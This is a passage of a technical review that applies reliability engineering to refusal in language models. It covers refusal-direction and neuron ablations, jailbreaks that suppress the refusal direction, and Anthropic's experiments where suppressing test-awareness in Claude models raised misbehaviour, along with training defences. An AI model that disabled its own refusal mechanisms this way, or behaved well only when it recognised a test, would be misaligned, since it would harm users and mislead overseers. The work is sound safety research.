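Whether a direction counts as a single point of failure also depends on the limit of resolution. These experiments remove the direction at every layer and every token position. An analyst who counts each layer's copy as a separate component would call these removals a cut set with dozens of members, and would not yet know whether it was minimal. The closest equivalent in a plant is the failure of every valve of one type.

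Much of the direction sits in relatively few coordinates of the residual stream, although this doesn't make any one of them critical. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) kept only the direction's largest coordinates and found that steering worked well as long as these held at least about half of its norm.

### Cones and independence

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute that a single direction controls refusal. They used gradients, rather than a comparison of average activations, to search for directions that control refusal and have little effect on harmless requests. The usual direction evidently affects more than refusal, because removing it from Gemma 2 2B lowered the model's score on a test of truthful answers from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the one they found lowered it only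 to 51.4.

They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Given perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$, they define a cone as every combination with no negative weights:

$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}, \quad \text{leaving out zero.}$$

They found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. To check a cone, they drew 256 directions from it and measured the attack success rate after removing each one. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions had little effect. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, possibly because their residual streams have more room for perpendicular directions.

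A cone alone is weak evidence of several mechanisms. In the two-neuron example, a single sum and a high threshold were enough to make every direction between the two neurons critical. Wollschläger and colleagues recognised that they needed a separate test of independence, and that being perpendicular was not enough. If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular, then

$$r\cdot\big(x - (x\cdot v)\,v\big) = r\cdot x ,$$

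so removing $v$ does not change how far the state lies along $r$. This is true only at the point of the ablation. Later layers read the altered state and write something different from what they would have written, and some of that difference can lie along $r$. When the researchers removed the usual refusal direction, a perpendicular one became weaker in later layers, and the same happened the other way round. Engineers call this a cascading failure. A pump that slows down whenever its partner stops is a poor backup, even if the two share no pipes.

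Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Let $x^{(\ell)}$ be the normal state at layer $\ell$ and $x^{(\ell)}_{-v}$ the state when $v$ is removed throughout. The condition is

$$\cos\big(x^{(\ell)}, r\big) = \cos\big(x^{(\ell)}_{-v}, r\big)$$

at every layer considered, and the same with $r$ and $v$ exchanged. With a penalty for violating this condition, they still found several directions in each model whose removal produced far more harmful answers than removing a random one. Each new direction tended to have less effect than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing them together had more effect the more of them the researchers removed, and with four or more it exceeded the effect of removing the usual direction.

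They conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal. Removing each direction by itself had an effect, which would not happen if the directions were perfect backups for one another. Because the effects accumulated, the directions look more like the inputs of an ADDER gate, where each loss brings more requests below the threshold for refusal. If removing any one direction ended refusal completely, the model would have several single points of failure instead of one.

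The researchers also mention, as a limitation, that they optimised every direction towards the same target responses, which they had generated with the help of the usual refusal direction. This could make the directions look more alike than the mechanisms really are.

### A shared core with a long tail

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as a missing attachment or a question about the model's childhood. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with seven to nine billion weights. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

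Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The models refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, usually until they refused almost everything. The wording of the refusals varied, with some directions leading to moral objections and others to statements that the model is not human or to short expressions of confusion.

Removing the directions gave less uniform results. The table shows the share of previously refused requests that the models no longer refused.

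| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category, median of 11 | 6.5% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| One category, highest of 11 | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| All categories mixed | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Directions computed from one category mostly transferred poorly to others, though three of the 11 did fairly well in Qwen. A direction computed from a mixture of all categories worked broadly in every model. Joad and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared core, and their autoencoder analysis supports this. A small set of features was active across all kinds of refusal, while many others, such as features for legal disclaimers, were active in only one or a few.

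A simple calculation shows why a core and a tail would produce this table. Let $c$ be the core and $s_1, \dots, s_{11}$ the parts specific to each category, all perpendicular and of length one. A request in category $j$ produces the state $c + s_j$, and the direction for category $i$ is $c + s_i$. Two such directions have a cosine similarity of exactly one half, in the middle of the typical range. Removing the direction for category $i$ from a request in category $j$ gives

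$$c + s_j - \tfrac12\,(c + s_i) ,$$

so half of the core is still there, which could well be enough for a refusal. The mixed direction is the average, $m = c + \tfrac{1}{11}\sum_i s_i$. Its dot product with the state is 12/11, the same as its dot product with itself, so the ablation subtracts exactly $m$ and leaves none of the core.

On this account, the core is critical and most of the 11 category directions are imprecise estimates of it, so their weak effects do not mean that refusal has backups. An analyst who tested the category directions one at a time would miss the single point of failure because none of them matches it closely enough.

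A comparison across papers shows how much the estimate matters. In Llama 3 8B, the general safety direction of Joad and colleagues ended only 14% of refusals, while the direction that Coalson and Hong used led to harmful answers on 92% of requests. The requests differed, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. The 14% figure is also hard to reconcile with Joad and colleagues' statement that removing this direction made safety refusals collapse.

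Even a well-chosen direction may contain parts that have no effect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) split a small model's refusal direction into autoencoder features. Only one feature produced the direction's causal effect, by making an opening word such as "As" more likely. The direction separated refusals from wrong answers rather than from harmful answers, so the result may not apply to safety refusals. It still suggests that a direction can control how a response starts, and that the rest of the refusal follows from that start.

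### Backups that feed the same direction

Coalson and Hong argue that removing one direction is enough to disable refusal in ordinary models, so its several directions, cones and long tail of features don't protect it against partial failure. They call such models fail-open, like an electric lock that opens when the power goes out, and propose training models to have working backups.

With the main direction removed, the models avoided a harmful answer on 8% to 40% of requests, depending on the model, which puts an upper limit on what the remaining directions can do. It is fair to say that Llama 3 and the smaller Gemma have hardly any backup. For Llama 2 and the larger Gemma, "not functional" is too strong unless most of the responses that avoided a harmful answer were failures of some other kind.

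The dormant features that Prakash and colleagues found seem to contradict this, since they partly restored refusal once the active ones were gone.

Both results can be right. Prakash and colleagues chose features with directions close to the refusal direction, so a dormant feature that switches on probably writes along that direction too. Removing the direction throughout the model erases whatever any feature, including a backup, writes along it. In the pumping system from the start of this report, the features correspond to the pumps and the direction corresponds to the valve. A second pump helps if the first one stops, but not if the valve closes.

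Rows of the model's weight matrices may be redundant in the same way. Eswar and colleagues concluded from their two largely different sets of rows that refusal lies in a redundant subspace. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* found that between 28% and 48% of the components upstream of the direction could reproduce 88% to 101% of the full steering effect. In two of its four models, the components left out could still produce 18% and 35% of the effect, so those models have a partial second route. These results concern the parts that feed refusal, so refusal could still depend on a single direction further along.

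### Six jailbreaks that weaken one direction

Ablation requires access to a model's internals, which most chatbot users don't have, so a single point of failure matters more if ordinary text can trigger it. Arditi and colleagues had already found that one kind of jailbreak, a string of text added to the request, suppresses the refusal direction. Coalson and Hong tested six kinds, including some that disguise the request and some that try to persuade the model. All six lowered the cosine similarity between the model's state and the refusal direction, by up to 83%.

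Cosine similarity depends on the state's total length as well as the strength of its component along the direction. If a state of length 10 has a component of 3 along the direction, the similarity is 0.3. If the jailbreak adds enough unrelated content to double the state's length, the similarity falls to 0.15 even though the component is still 3. Part of the 83% could therefore be due to dilution. Observing a fall in similarity also doesn't prove that the fall caused the harmful answer.

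A restoration test gives better evidence, though only for one model and one attack. A version of Gemma 2 9B with extra safety training still gave harmful answers to 82% of requests under a jailbreak that scrambles word order. The attack had reduced activity along the refusal direction by 96%. When Coalson and Hong restored that activity, the rate fell to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. Restoring the direction was enough to stop the attack, but the test does not rule out other important changes, because adding a refusal direction can also make models refuse harmless requests.

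There is also evidence that different jailbreaks work differently inside the model. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a jailbreak would succeed. The classifiers often failed on kinds of attack missing from their training data. If success depended only on how weak one direction became, a classifier could have learned to measure that direction and should have worked well on new kinds of attack. Most likely, jailbreaks work through different mechanisms, and weakening the refusal direction is a common part of them but not the whole explanation.

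For a fault tree, the result means that failures that look separate can have one cause. Suppose an analyst lists the 11 category directions as independent components, and each fails on 10% of requests. Under that assumption, all 11 would almost never fail together. But a prompt that suppresses their shared core weakens all of them at once. This is a common-cause failure, the usual reason redundant equipment is less reliable than calculated. A flood, for instance, can stop two pumps that are unlikely to break down on the same day by chance.

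### The beta factor

The simplest way to include common causes in a fault tree is the beta-factor model. It divides each component's failure probability $Q$ into two parts. A share $\beta$ comes from a cause that disables all the redundant components together, and the rest comes from causes that affect one component at a time. For two components,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta Q + (1-\beta Q)\,\big((1-\beta)\,Q\big)^2 .$$

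Take two backups that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, $\beta = 0$ and both fail together 1% of the time. If half the failures are shared, the common cause occurs with probability 0.05 and each component's own cause also has probability 0.05, so

$$P(\text{both fail}) = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05^2 = 0.052 .$$

The risk is five times as high, although each component looks about as reliable as before. (Each now fails 9.75% of the time, because both causes sometimes occur at once.) The second backup cuts the risk by a factor of ten in the first case and by only about half in the second.

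| Share of failures with a common cause | Two backups, both fail | Three backups, all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

A third backup greatly reduces the risk when failures are independent, but barely reduces it when half of them have a common cause. No number of backups can bring the risk below $\beta Q$.

In the fault tree, the common cause becomes a basic event of its own. With $S$ for the shared cause and $A$ and $B$ for the separate failures,

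$$T = S + A\cdot B ,$$

which is the pumping system once more, with the shared cause in the place of the valve. It is a single point of failure even though neither backup is, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it accounts for about 95% of the occasions on which both fail. Testing every component and every pair by ablation would not reveal it, because $S$ is not a component. It is something that happens to components, such as a flood or a prompt.

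An analyst could estimate $\beta$ for two refusal directions by counting the harmful requests on which both fail. Suppose each direction is too weak to produce a refusal on 100 of 1,000 requests. If the failures were independent, both directions would fail on about 10 requests. If the analyst instead finds about 52, then $\beta$ is roughly one half. The sample should include disguised requests, since the count misses any common cause that never occurs in the sample.

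The estimate would still describe only requests like those in the sample. People who write jailbreaks keep the prompts that work, whereas floods aren't aimed at the plants where they would do the most damage. If one kind of prompt suppresses both directions, an attacker who has found it can use it every time. The probability of $S$ is then close to 1, whatever the value of $\beta$ for ordinary requests.

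### Shared failures among alignment techniques

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to whole alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make models behave as intended. Many researchers now favour defence in depth, in which several imperfect techniques protect against one another's failures. Dung and Mai consider ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. With $\beta = 0.5$ it would be about one in twenty, so even moderate correlation removes almost all the benefit.

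To see how much real techniques have in common, they compared seven of them against seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique may not provide safety. Three techniques fit easily into the way companies train models now. One rewards responses that human raters prefer, one uses ratings from another AI system, and one has a weaker model supervise a stronger one. All three share five failure modes:

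- AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps;
- models learn early in training to appear aligned when they are not;
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in general;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- models generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

Dung and Mai attribute much of this overlap to the standard training process that all three techniques rely on. They call their analysis exploratory, and they support it with argument rather than experiments. They consider only whether a technique can fail under some condition, not how often that condition will arise, so their analysis gives no value for $\beta$.

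They recommend that research should often favour a technique with unusual failure modes over a more reliable one that fails alongside the rest. The beta-factor model supports this. When a technique that fails 10% of the time is paired with an equally reliable one, both fail together 5.2% of the time if half their failures are shared. When it is paired with one that fails twice as often, but independently, both fail together 2% of the time.

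Their most promising affordable pair is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes behaviour by adjusting directions in activation space. They judge that the two share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation from alignment training. In their view, four of the other five techniques are also vulnerable to it. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain and predict but do not act. Adding more techniques to the pair would therefore do little about that risk unless Scientist AI was one of them.

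## How much safety behaviour depends on single neurons, heads and layers

The refusal direction is critical in many models, but no single neuron has to be critical, because thousands of neurons can write along that direction. Several groups have measured how much safety behaviour depends on neurons, attention heads and layers, and their estimates range from one neuron per model to 20,000. Much of that range arises because some researchers add the effects of safety training to a model that lacks them, while others remove components from a model that already behaves safely.

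### Copying activations from a safer model

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B in two stages, first to follow instructions and then to prefer harmless answers. They ranked neurons by how much their activity differed between the two stages. Then, as the first-stage model wrote responses, they replaced the activations of its 20,000 top-ranked neurons at every token with those of the second-stage model. This is a restoration test in which the model without safety training takes the place of the disrupted run.

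An automated scorer rated each response for harm. Chen, Wang and colleagues report that restoring 20,000 neurons, 3% to 6% of the total, recovered over 90% of the second-stage models' safety in the first-stage models. Restoring random neurons from the same layers had no effect. However, the 90% seems to come from comparing raw scores, which include safety that the first-stage models already had. The published scores can also be used to calculate a stricter measure, the share of the safety gap between the two models that the restored neurons closed.

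| Model receiving the activations, and test set | Llama 2 | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage model, BeaverTails | 102% | 97% | 81% |
| First-stage model, HarmBench | 81% | 82% | 71% |
| Model before either stage, BeaverTails | 67% | 66% | 63% |

The 20,000 neurons are therefore sufficient for most of the effect of safety training, so they are nearly a path set. The test approximates the Birnbaum importance of the whole group when every other effect of the training is missing, but it doesn't measure the importance of any single neuron. The set is probably far from minimal. Safety improved gradually as the researchers restored more neurons, so no small group stood out.

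The training method also limits the conclusion. To keep the neurons comparable, Chen, Wang and colleagues used a lightweight method that only rescales the activations of feed-forward neurons, so attention heads could not have stored any of the change from training. Developers usually adjust all the weights, which could concentrate the change in fewer components or spread it across more.

A second experiment comes closer to a test of necessity. The researchers also trained versions of the models to be helpful, and found about 15,000 neurons that ranked highly for both safety and helpfulness. When they replaced these neurons' activations in the safety-trained models with those from the helpful models, harm scores rose by 9.7 points in Llama 2, 7.4 in Mistral and 2.8 in Gemma. The increases in Llama 2 and Mistral cancelled all the gains from safety training. But the new activations came from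 models trained to comply, so some of the damage may be what Li and Janson call spoofing, in which the neurons push the model towards answering rather than merely ceasing to support refusal.

Some of the study's evidence is only correlational. A classifier that read 1,500 of the neurons before the model responded could predict whether the response would be harmful, with 79.4% accuracy on held-out test sets. This accuracy does not show that the neurons contribute to safety, since a pressure gauge can also predict that a pump is about to fail without helping the pump to run.

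### Transplanting weights

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights instead of activations. They transplanted parts of a safety-trained reasoning model with seven billion weights into the original model its developers had started from. Their largest test used 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the original answered, so a complete transplant would produce 100 refusals and no transplant would produce 0. The researchers read all the answers themselves instead of relying on an automated judge.

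| Weights transplanted | Refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward blocks in all layers | 61 |
| Attention in all layers | 8 |
| First half of the layers | 24 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 |
| First, middle or last five layers | 8 each |
| Feed-forward blocks in layers 8–11 | 13 |

These are tests of sufficiency, but some of them double as tests of necessity. A model with safety-trained feed-forward weights and original attention weights is also, apart from a few leftover weights, the safety-trained model with its attention training undone. Undoing the attention training therefore costs 39 refusals, and undoing the feed-forward training costs 92. With the loss of refusal as the top event, the joint importance of the two is

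$$J = 1 - 0.92 - 0.39 + 0 = -0.31 .$$

The two are therefore complements, and 31 of the 100 refusals appear only when both are in place.

Feed-forward weights contributed more in total than attention weights, and Zong and colleagues conclude that they dominate. But the feed-forward blocks in this architecture have about seven times as many weights as the attention heads, and per weight the two contributed about equally. The experiment treats attention as one component, so it cannot show whether any single head is critical.

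The evidence that safety behaviour is concentrated in the middle layers is also weaker than it first appears. The feed-forward blocks of layers 8–11 ranked first in all six searches, which covered two pairs of models and three sets of prompts. But a secondary criterion decided two of those searches, because every group of four layers scored zero in one and five of the seven groups tied in the other. On the 100 requests, layers 8–11 produced 13 refusals and the next best group produced 11, a gap that could easily be chance. Layer 8 alone produced between 3 and 6 refusals out of 30, depending on the prompts.

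In the second pair of models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, no group of four layers produced more than 2 refusals out of 30, while all the feed-forward blocks together produced up to 21. Refusal in these models depends on weights in many layers acting together.

Adding safety-trained weights did not always increase refusals. As the researchers added groups of layers in the best order they could find, the number of refusals rose from 13 to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64, then fell to 61 with the last group. With another set of prompts, it fell from 24 to 19 out of 30. In a coherent system, repairing a component cannot make the system perform worse. Some of the fall may come from the search, which picked the highest-scoring group at each step until only one was left, so luck could inflate every count except the last.

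The weights that transfer refusal evidently also transfer some of the tendency to refuse harmless requests. Of 100 such requests that the safety-trained model refused, the model with all the feed-forward weights transplanted refused 33.

### Removing neurons from ten models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested the effect of removing neurons from ten vision-language models, which accept both images and text and had 2 to 32 billion weights. They set neurons to their average activity on harmless requests and selected those for which this lowered the probability of an opening refusal word significantly more than it did for control neurons. They then repeated the search twice, each time switching off the neurons they had already found.

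This gave between 48 and 130 neurons per model, roughly one in 10,000. In the five models whose layers the paper maps, most were in the feed-forward blocks of middle layers, which fits the transplant results. The first round found only 38% to 78% of them. Li and colleagues interpret the rest as backups that self-repair had hidden. That is plausible, but each round could test only a fixed number of candidates, so some neurons may not have been tested in the first round.

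The researchers then ablated all the neurons they had found in a model together. The table shows results for five of the ten models on 472 harmful requests, each with several kinds of image or none. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response was a refusal. Birnbaum importance and RAW here apply to the whole group of neurons, at the working state.

| Model | Neurons | Answered, intact | Answered, ablated | Birnbaum importance | RAW | Highest possible RAW |
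|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 7.0% | 94.0% | 0.87 | 13 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 15.2% | 87.2% | 0.72 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 27.5% | 92.5% | 0.65 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 1.6% | 28.3% | 0.27 | 18 | 63 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 1.7% | 9.7% | 0.08 | 5.7 | 59 |

In the first three models, these neurons are necessary for most refusals, so they form a cut set for most of the requests. In the last two, most refusals remain without them. RAW alone would not show this difference, because it is 5.7 for both Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which loses most of its refusals, and Qwen3.5-9B, which keeps nearly all of them.

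The effect also depends heavily on the prompts. Ablating the same 51 neurons in GLM lowered the refusal rate by 65 percentage points on these 472 requests, but by only 8 points on 200 requests from another collection. Models nearly always refuse the 472 requests, so the rate had further to fall.

For some models, the ablation changed the wording of refusals more than the decision to refuse. Li and colleagues divided the fall in refusals, as judged by GPT-4o, by the fall in stock refusal phrases. The ratio ranged from 0.09, where the model had mostly stopped using the phrases but still refused, to 1.88. GPT-4o's biases affect the intact and ablated models in similar ways, so the differences between them should be more reliable than the refusal rates themselves.

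General damage to the models is unlikely to explain the results in the table. Ablating the neurons changed perplexity by at most 7.4%, and general-knowledge scores moved by no more than 0.3 points in the seven models tested. In a related experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the 100 directions that best separated harmful from harmless text lowered refusal by 7 points. Removing 500 lowered it by 27 points but, by contrast with the neuron ablations, raised perplexity nearly twelvefold, so the model had largely stopped working.

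Refusal of harmful images was much harder to localise. The same search found between zero and nine neurons per model. Ablating them lowered refusal by up to 40 points on images from the sources used in the search, but changed it by at most 6.3 points on other images. The neurons probably respond to peculiarities of the first set of images.

Kazemi and colleagues report in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) that one neuron can be critical to refusal in each of seven models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion weights.

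### What "no single layer is necessary" means

An independent replication of the refusal-direction experiment, also from 2026, tested individual layers of Llama 3.1 8B. When the researcher removed the direction at all 32 layers, the model answered 97 of 100 harmful requests, by a keyword count. When the researcher removed it at every layer except layer 12, the model answered 98, even though removing the direction at layer 12 alone had a larger effect than removing it at any other single layer. The researcher concluded that no single layer is necessary.

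The experiment shows only that the other 31 layers form a cut set, so refusal can fail even when layer 12 works. It doesn't show whether refusal needs layer 12, which depends on what happens when that layer alone fails. Refusal failed in the experiment because the ablation at layer 13 erased whatever layer 12 had written to the residual stream along the refusal direction. The experiment also ablated only that direction and left the rest of each layer's output in place, so it didn't test the removal of whole layers.

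### How the findings fit together

A small imaginary model can produce all of these results. It has ten neurons, two in each of five layers, and each neuron adds 1 to a total. An eleventh neuron in a later layer passes the total on, and the model refuses if the amount passed on is at least 6.

- Removing both neurons in any of the five layers leaves a total of 8, so none of those layers is necessary.
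- Restoring one of those layers in a model with all eleven neurons off does nothing, so none of them is sufficient.
- Removing any five of the ten neurons ends refusal, so there are cut sets of five.
- Removing the eleventh neuron ends refusal immediately, so it is a single point of failure.
- Restoring refusal from nothing takes seven neurons, six of the ten and the eleventh.

A restoration study of this model would find that refusal takes seven neurons, and a removal study would find that it depends on one. Both findings would be correct. A large path set is not evidence against a single point of failure, because every path set must include that component.

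Restoration and transplant studies are also limited to detecting what safety training changed, because they compare a model before and after that training. Suppose a neuron already detected harmful requests before the training, which only changed later layers so that the neuron's output triggered refusal. Refusal could then depend completely on this neuron, but transplanting it would change nothing because its weights would be the same in both models. It might also rank low in a comparison of activations.

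The studies also define "neuron" differently. Chen, Wang and colleagues count one activation per feed-forward neuron, while Li and colleagues count several internal values separately and include the outputs of attention. Their counts of 20,000 and about 100 also come from different stopping rules, one based on how much safety the neurons restored and the other on statistical significance. None of these studies tested attention heads one at a time, so they don't show whether any head is a single point of failure for refusal.

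### Suppressing the recognition of a test

All the results so far concern refusal in open models. Anthropic has run similar tests on its own closed models to study a different question, whether they behave well partly because they recognise that they are being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can show up in a model's internal activity even when the model writes nothing about it.

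*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, an online review, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's tests normally and in 8% once researchers suppressed a direction that represents being tested. On these figures, the direction's Birnbaum importance is 0.08, and its RAW is undefined because the intact model's rate is zero. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes the same work more cautiously, saying that suppression sometimes increased misaligned responses, so the 8% may apply to only one version of the experiment.

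Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and described it in the system card, its 2026 report on the model. The researchers weakened three directions, which represented being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. They weakened these about as much as they could while keeping the model's output normal, to avoid mistaking general damage for misbehaviour. As a control, they also weakened directions for unrelated contrasts, such as a train arriving or leaving.

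Misbehaviour rose moderately, and more than it did with the unrelated directions. Cooperation with people trying to misuse the model increased most. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with the directions weakened, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did normally. The representation therefore contributes to good behaviour in tests, but most of that behaviour does not depend on it.

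This component is unusual because researchers can estimate how often it is off in real use. Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns during behavioural tests, with another 9.4% unclear. In 465 transcripts of its staff using the model for coding, the share was about 0.3%. The failure probability $X$ is therefore close to 1 in ordinary use, so users face a risk close to $R_1$, the risk with the component off. Tests in which the representation is active would understate that risk. Anthropic cautions that real high-stakes work might trigger the representation more often than coding does.

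Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a further rise in how often the model mentions being tested, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### One set of neurons, two behaviours

Suppressing evaluation awareness could also weaken refusal directly if the two share components. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues tested this in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), using open reasoning models with 32 billion weights, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They identified neurons whose activity changed when the reasoning mentioned a test, and fixed each neuron's activity at its average over the rest of the reasoning.

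Holding 5,000 neurons in this way, about 0.3% of those in QwQ-32B, reduced the share of responses that mentioned a test to at most 1.4%. The share had been between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and test set. Holding random neurons had little effect, and accuracy on general tests did not change. For this behaviour, the 5,000 neurons are a cut set or very close to one, although nobody has shown that the set is minimal.

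Refusal also fell in QwQ-32B. The clearest evidence comes from harmful questions on which the model never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention, so a loss of such remarks cannot explain the fall. Holding 30,000 neurons lowered refusal on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%. As a group, the 30,000 neurons have a Birnbaum importance of 0.10 and a RAW of 1.2, out of a possible 2.3.

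Feng and colleagues then repeated the intervention but preserved what the neurons wrote along the refusal direction. The difference between the two versions shows how much of the fall came from that direct contribution. On a larger set of 440 questions, each run three times, they divided the total fall in refusal into three parts:

- 48% to 57% came from the neurons' direct contribution to the refusal direction;
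- 4% to 10%, at most, came from the missing remarks about tests, and the true figure could be zero;
- 39% to 47% came from weaker internal awareness or from other changes that the experiment could not separate.

Both behaviours depend on these neurons, so a fault tree that gave each behaviour its own neurons would treat one failure as two independent ones. The behaviours are only partly linked, though, since holding just 1,000 neurons sharply reduced mentions of tests and left refusal almost unchanged.

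If Claude models share components in a similar way, some of the extra misbehaviour in Anthropic's experiments came from weaker refusal and would have appeared even if the model had still recognised every test. The results fit this explanation, since cooperation with misuse increased the most, which is what weaker refusal would produce. Repeating those experiments with the refusal direction held at its normal level would show how much of the increase remains.

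## Training models so that no single component is critical

A ranking of components is useful if acting on it lowers the risk. When engineers find a single point of failure, they usually add a backup. Developers can't directly add a second refusal mechanism to a language model, but they can switch a component off during training and teach the model to refuse without it.

Training a model with a component switched off directly lowers that component's Birnbaum importance, $R_1 - R_0$, where $R_0$ is the risk while the component works and $R_1$ is the risk once it has failed. Ordinary safety training reduces $R_0$, whereas training with the component off reduces $R_1$, which brings the difference closer to zero. However, the model may come to depend on some other component instead, so a convincing test has to include components that stayed on throughout the training.

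### Removing one direction at random

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a method called DeepRefusal in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. They find a model's refusal direction once, before training. At each training step, they randomly pick about half the layers, then about half the tokens within those layers, and remove the direction there. They train the model to refuse harmful requests despite this removal, including when its response already begins with harmful text.

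How often they remove the direction makes a large difference. The table shows one comparison on Llama 3 8B, where the removal probability applies first to layers and then to tokens. The harmless requests include many that sound harmful.

| Probability of removal in training | Harmful requests answered once the direction is gone | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
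| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

When the probability was set to 0.5, the method worked much less well on Llama 2 7B, which still answered 36.9% of harmful requests without its refusal direction. The result for Llama 3 also looks weaker in a test by another team, Coalson and Hong, who estimated the refusal direction of a DeepRefusal model in two ways. The model gave harmful answers to 16% of requests after they removed the direction estimated from average activations, and to 37.5% after they removed the one found with gradients.

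In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) criticize such methods in general, arguing that the robustness they produce is tied to the particular estimate used in training. The model learns to do without one vector, but a slightly different vector may still be critical.

### Ten rounds of removal

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* tries to solve this by searching again after each round of training. Each of the ten rounds has three steps.

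1. Find a refusal direction in the current model. The search starts from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. It then uses gradients to adjust the direction, so that adding it causes refusal and removing it prevents refusal.
2. Add this direction to the list of those found so far, and compute perpendicular unit vectors that span the whole list. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $Q$, the operation

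$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h$$

removes every direction on the list from a state $h$ at once. Coalson and Hong apply it at every layer and token when the prompt is harmful.

3. Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts with all these directions missing. On 4,700 harmless prompts, leave the states alone and keep the next-token probabilities close to those of the original model.

Unlike DeepRefusal, cumulative removal keeps earlier directions off when it removes a new one. If the training removed only the newest direction, the model could go back to an older one. Coalson and Hong trained a version of Llama 3 8B this way for comparison. It learned several directions that could each cause refusal when added, but removing its ten directions together raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 97%. The same test raised the rate from 0% to only 1% in the model trained with cumulative removal.

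The ten directions are therefore a cut set for nearly all requests in the first model and for almost none in the second. But the last round of cumulative training removed these same ten directions, so the 1% was measured under a failure the model had already been trained on, though with different prompts.

Jailbreaks are a more independent test, because the training didn't include any. Coalson and Hong ran six kinds of jailbreak against five models with 2 to 14 billion weights, and compared their method with four others. Among these, latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for disturbances of a model's internal activity that cause harmful answers, then trains the model to resist them. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) does the same with disturbances of the input vectors. Augmented refusal training teaches the model to stop and refuse after it has started a harmful answer.

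| Training | Harmful answers under jailbreaks | Harmless prompts answered | Forward and backward passes per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 28.4% | 95.4% | – |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 88.5% | about 2 of each |
| LAT | 2.1% | 77.6% | 11 of each |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 76.9% | 1 of each |
| CAT | 4.5% | 70.5% | 11 of each |
| Augmented refusal training | 11.1% | 77.8% | 1 of each |

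Fail-closed training leads LAT by 0.44 percentage points, which is not statistically significant ($p = 0.051$), and LAT did better on two of the five models. On Gemma 2 9B, a jailbreak that scrambles word order produced harmful answers to 21.5% of requests after fail-closed training and to none after LAT. The stronger argument for fail-closed training is that it achieves similar safety while refusing far fewer harmless prompts.

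This training reduced compliance with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, from 72% to 46% in Llama 2 7B and from 100% to 76% in Gemma 2 9B. Accuracy on general tests hardly changed. The extra computation is modest, and Coalson and Hong estimate that fewer rounds, less data and a lighter form of training could cut it by a factor of about eight.

### Masking 8,000 neurons

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, apply the same idea to neurons in a method they call distributed safety alignment. They first score every feed-forward neuron on harmful requests paired with refusals. If $L$ is the loss on the refusal text and $a_i$ the neuron's activation, the score is the average over requests and tokens of

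$$\max\!\left(0,\; -a_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}\right).$$

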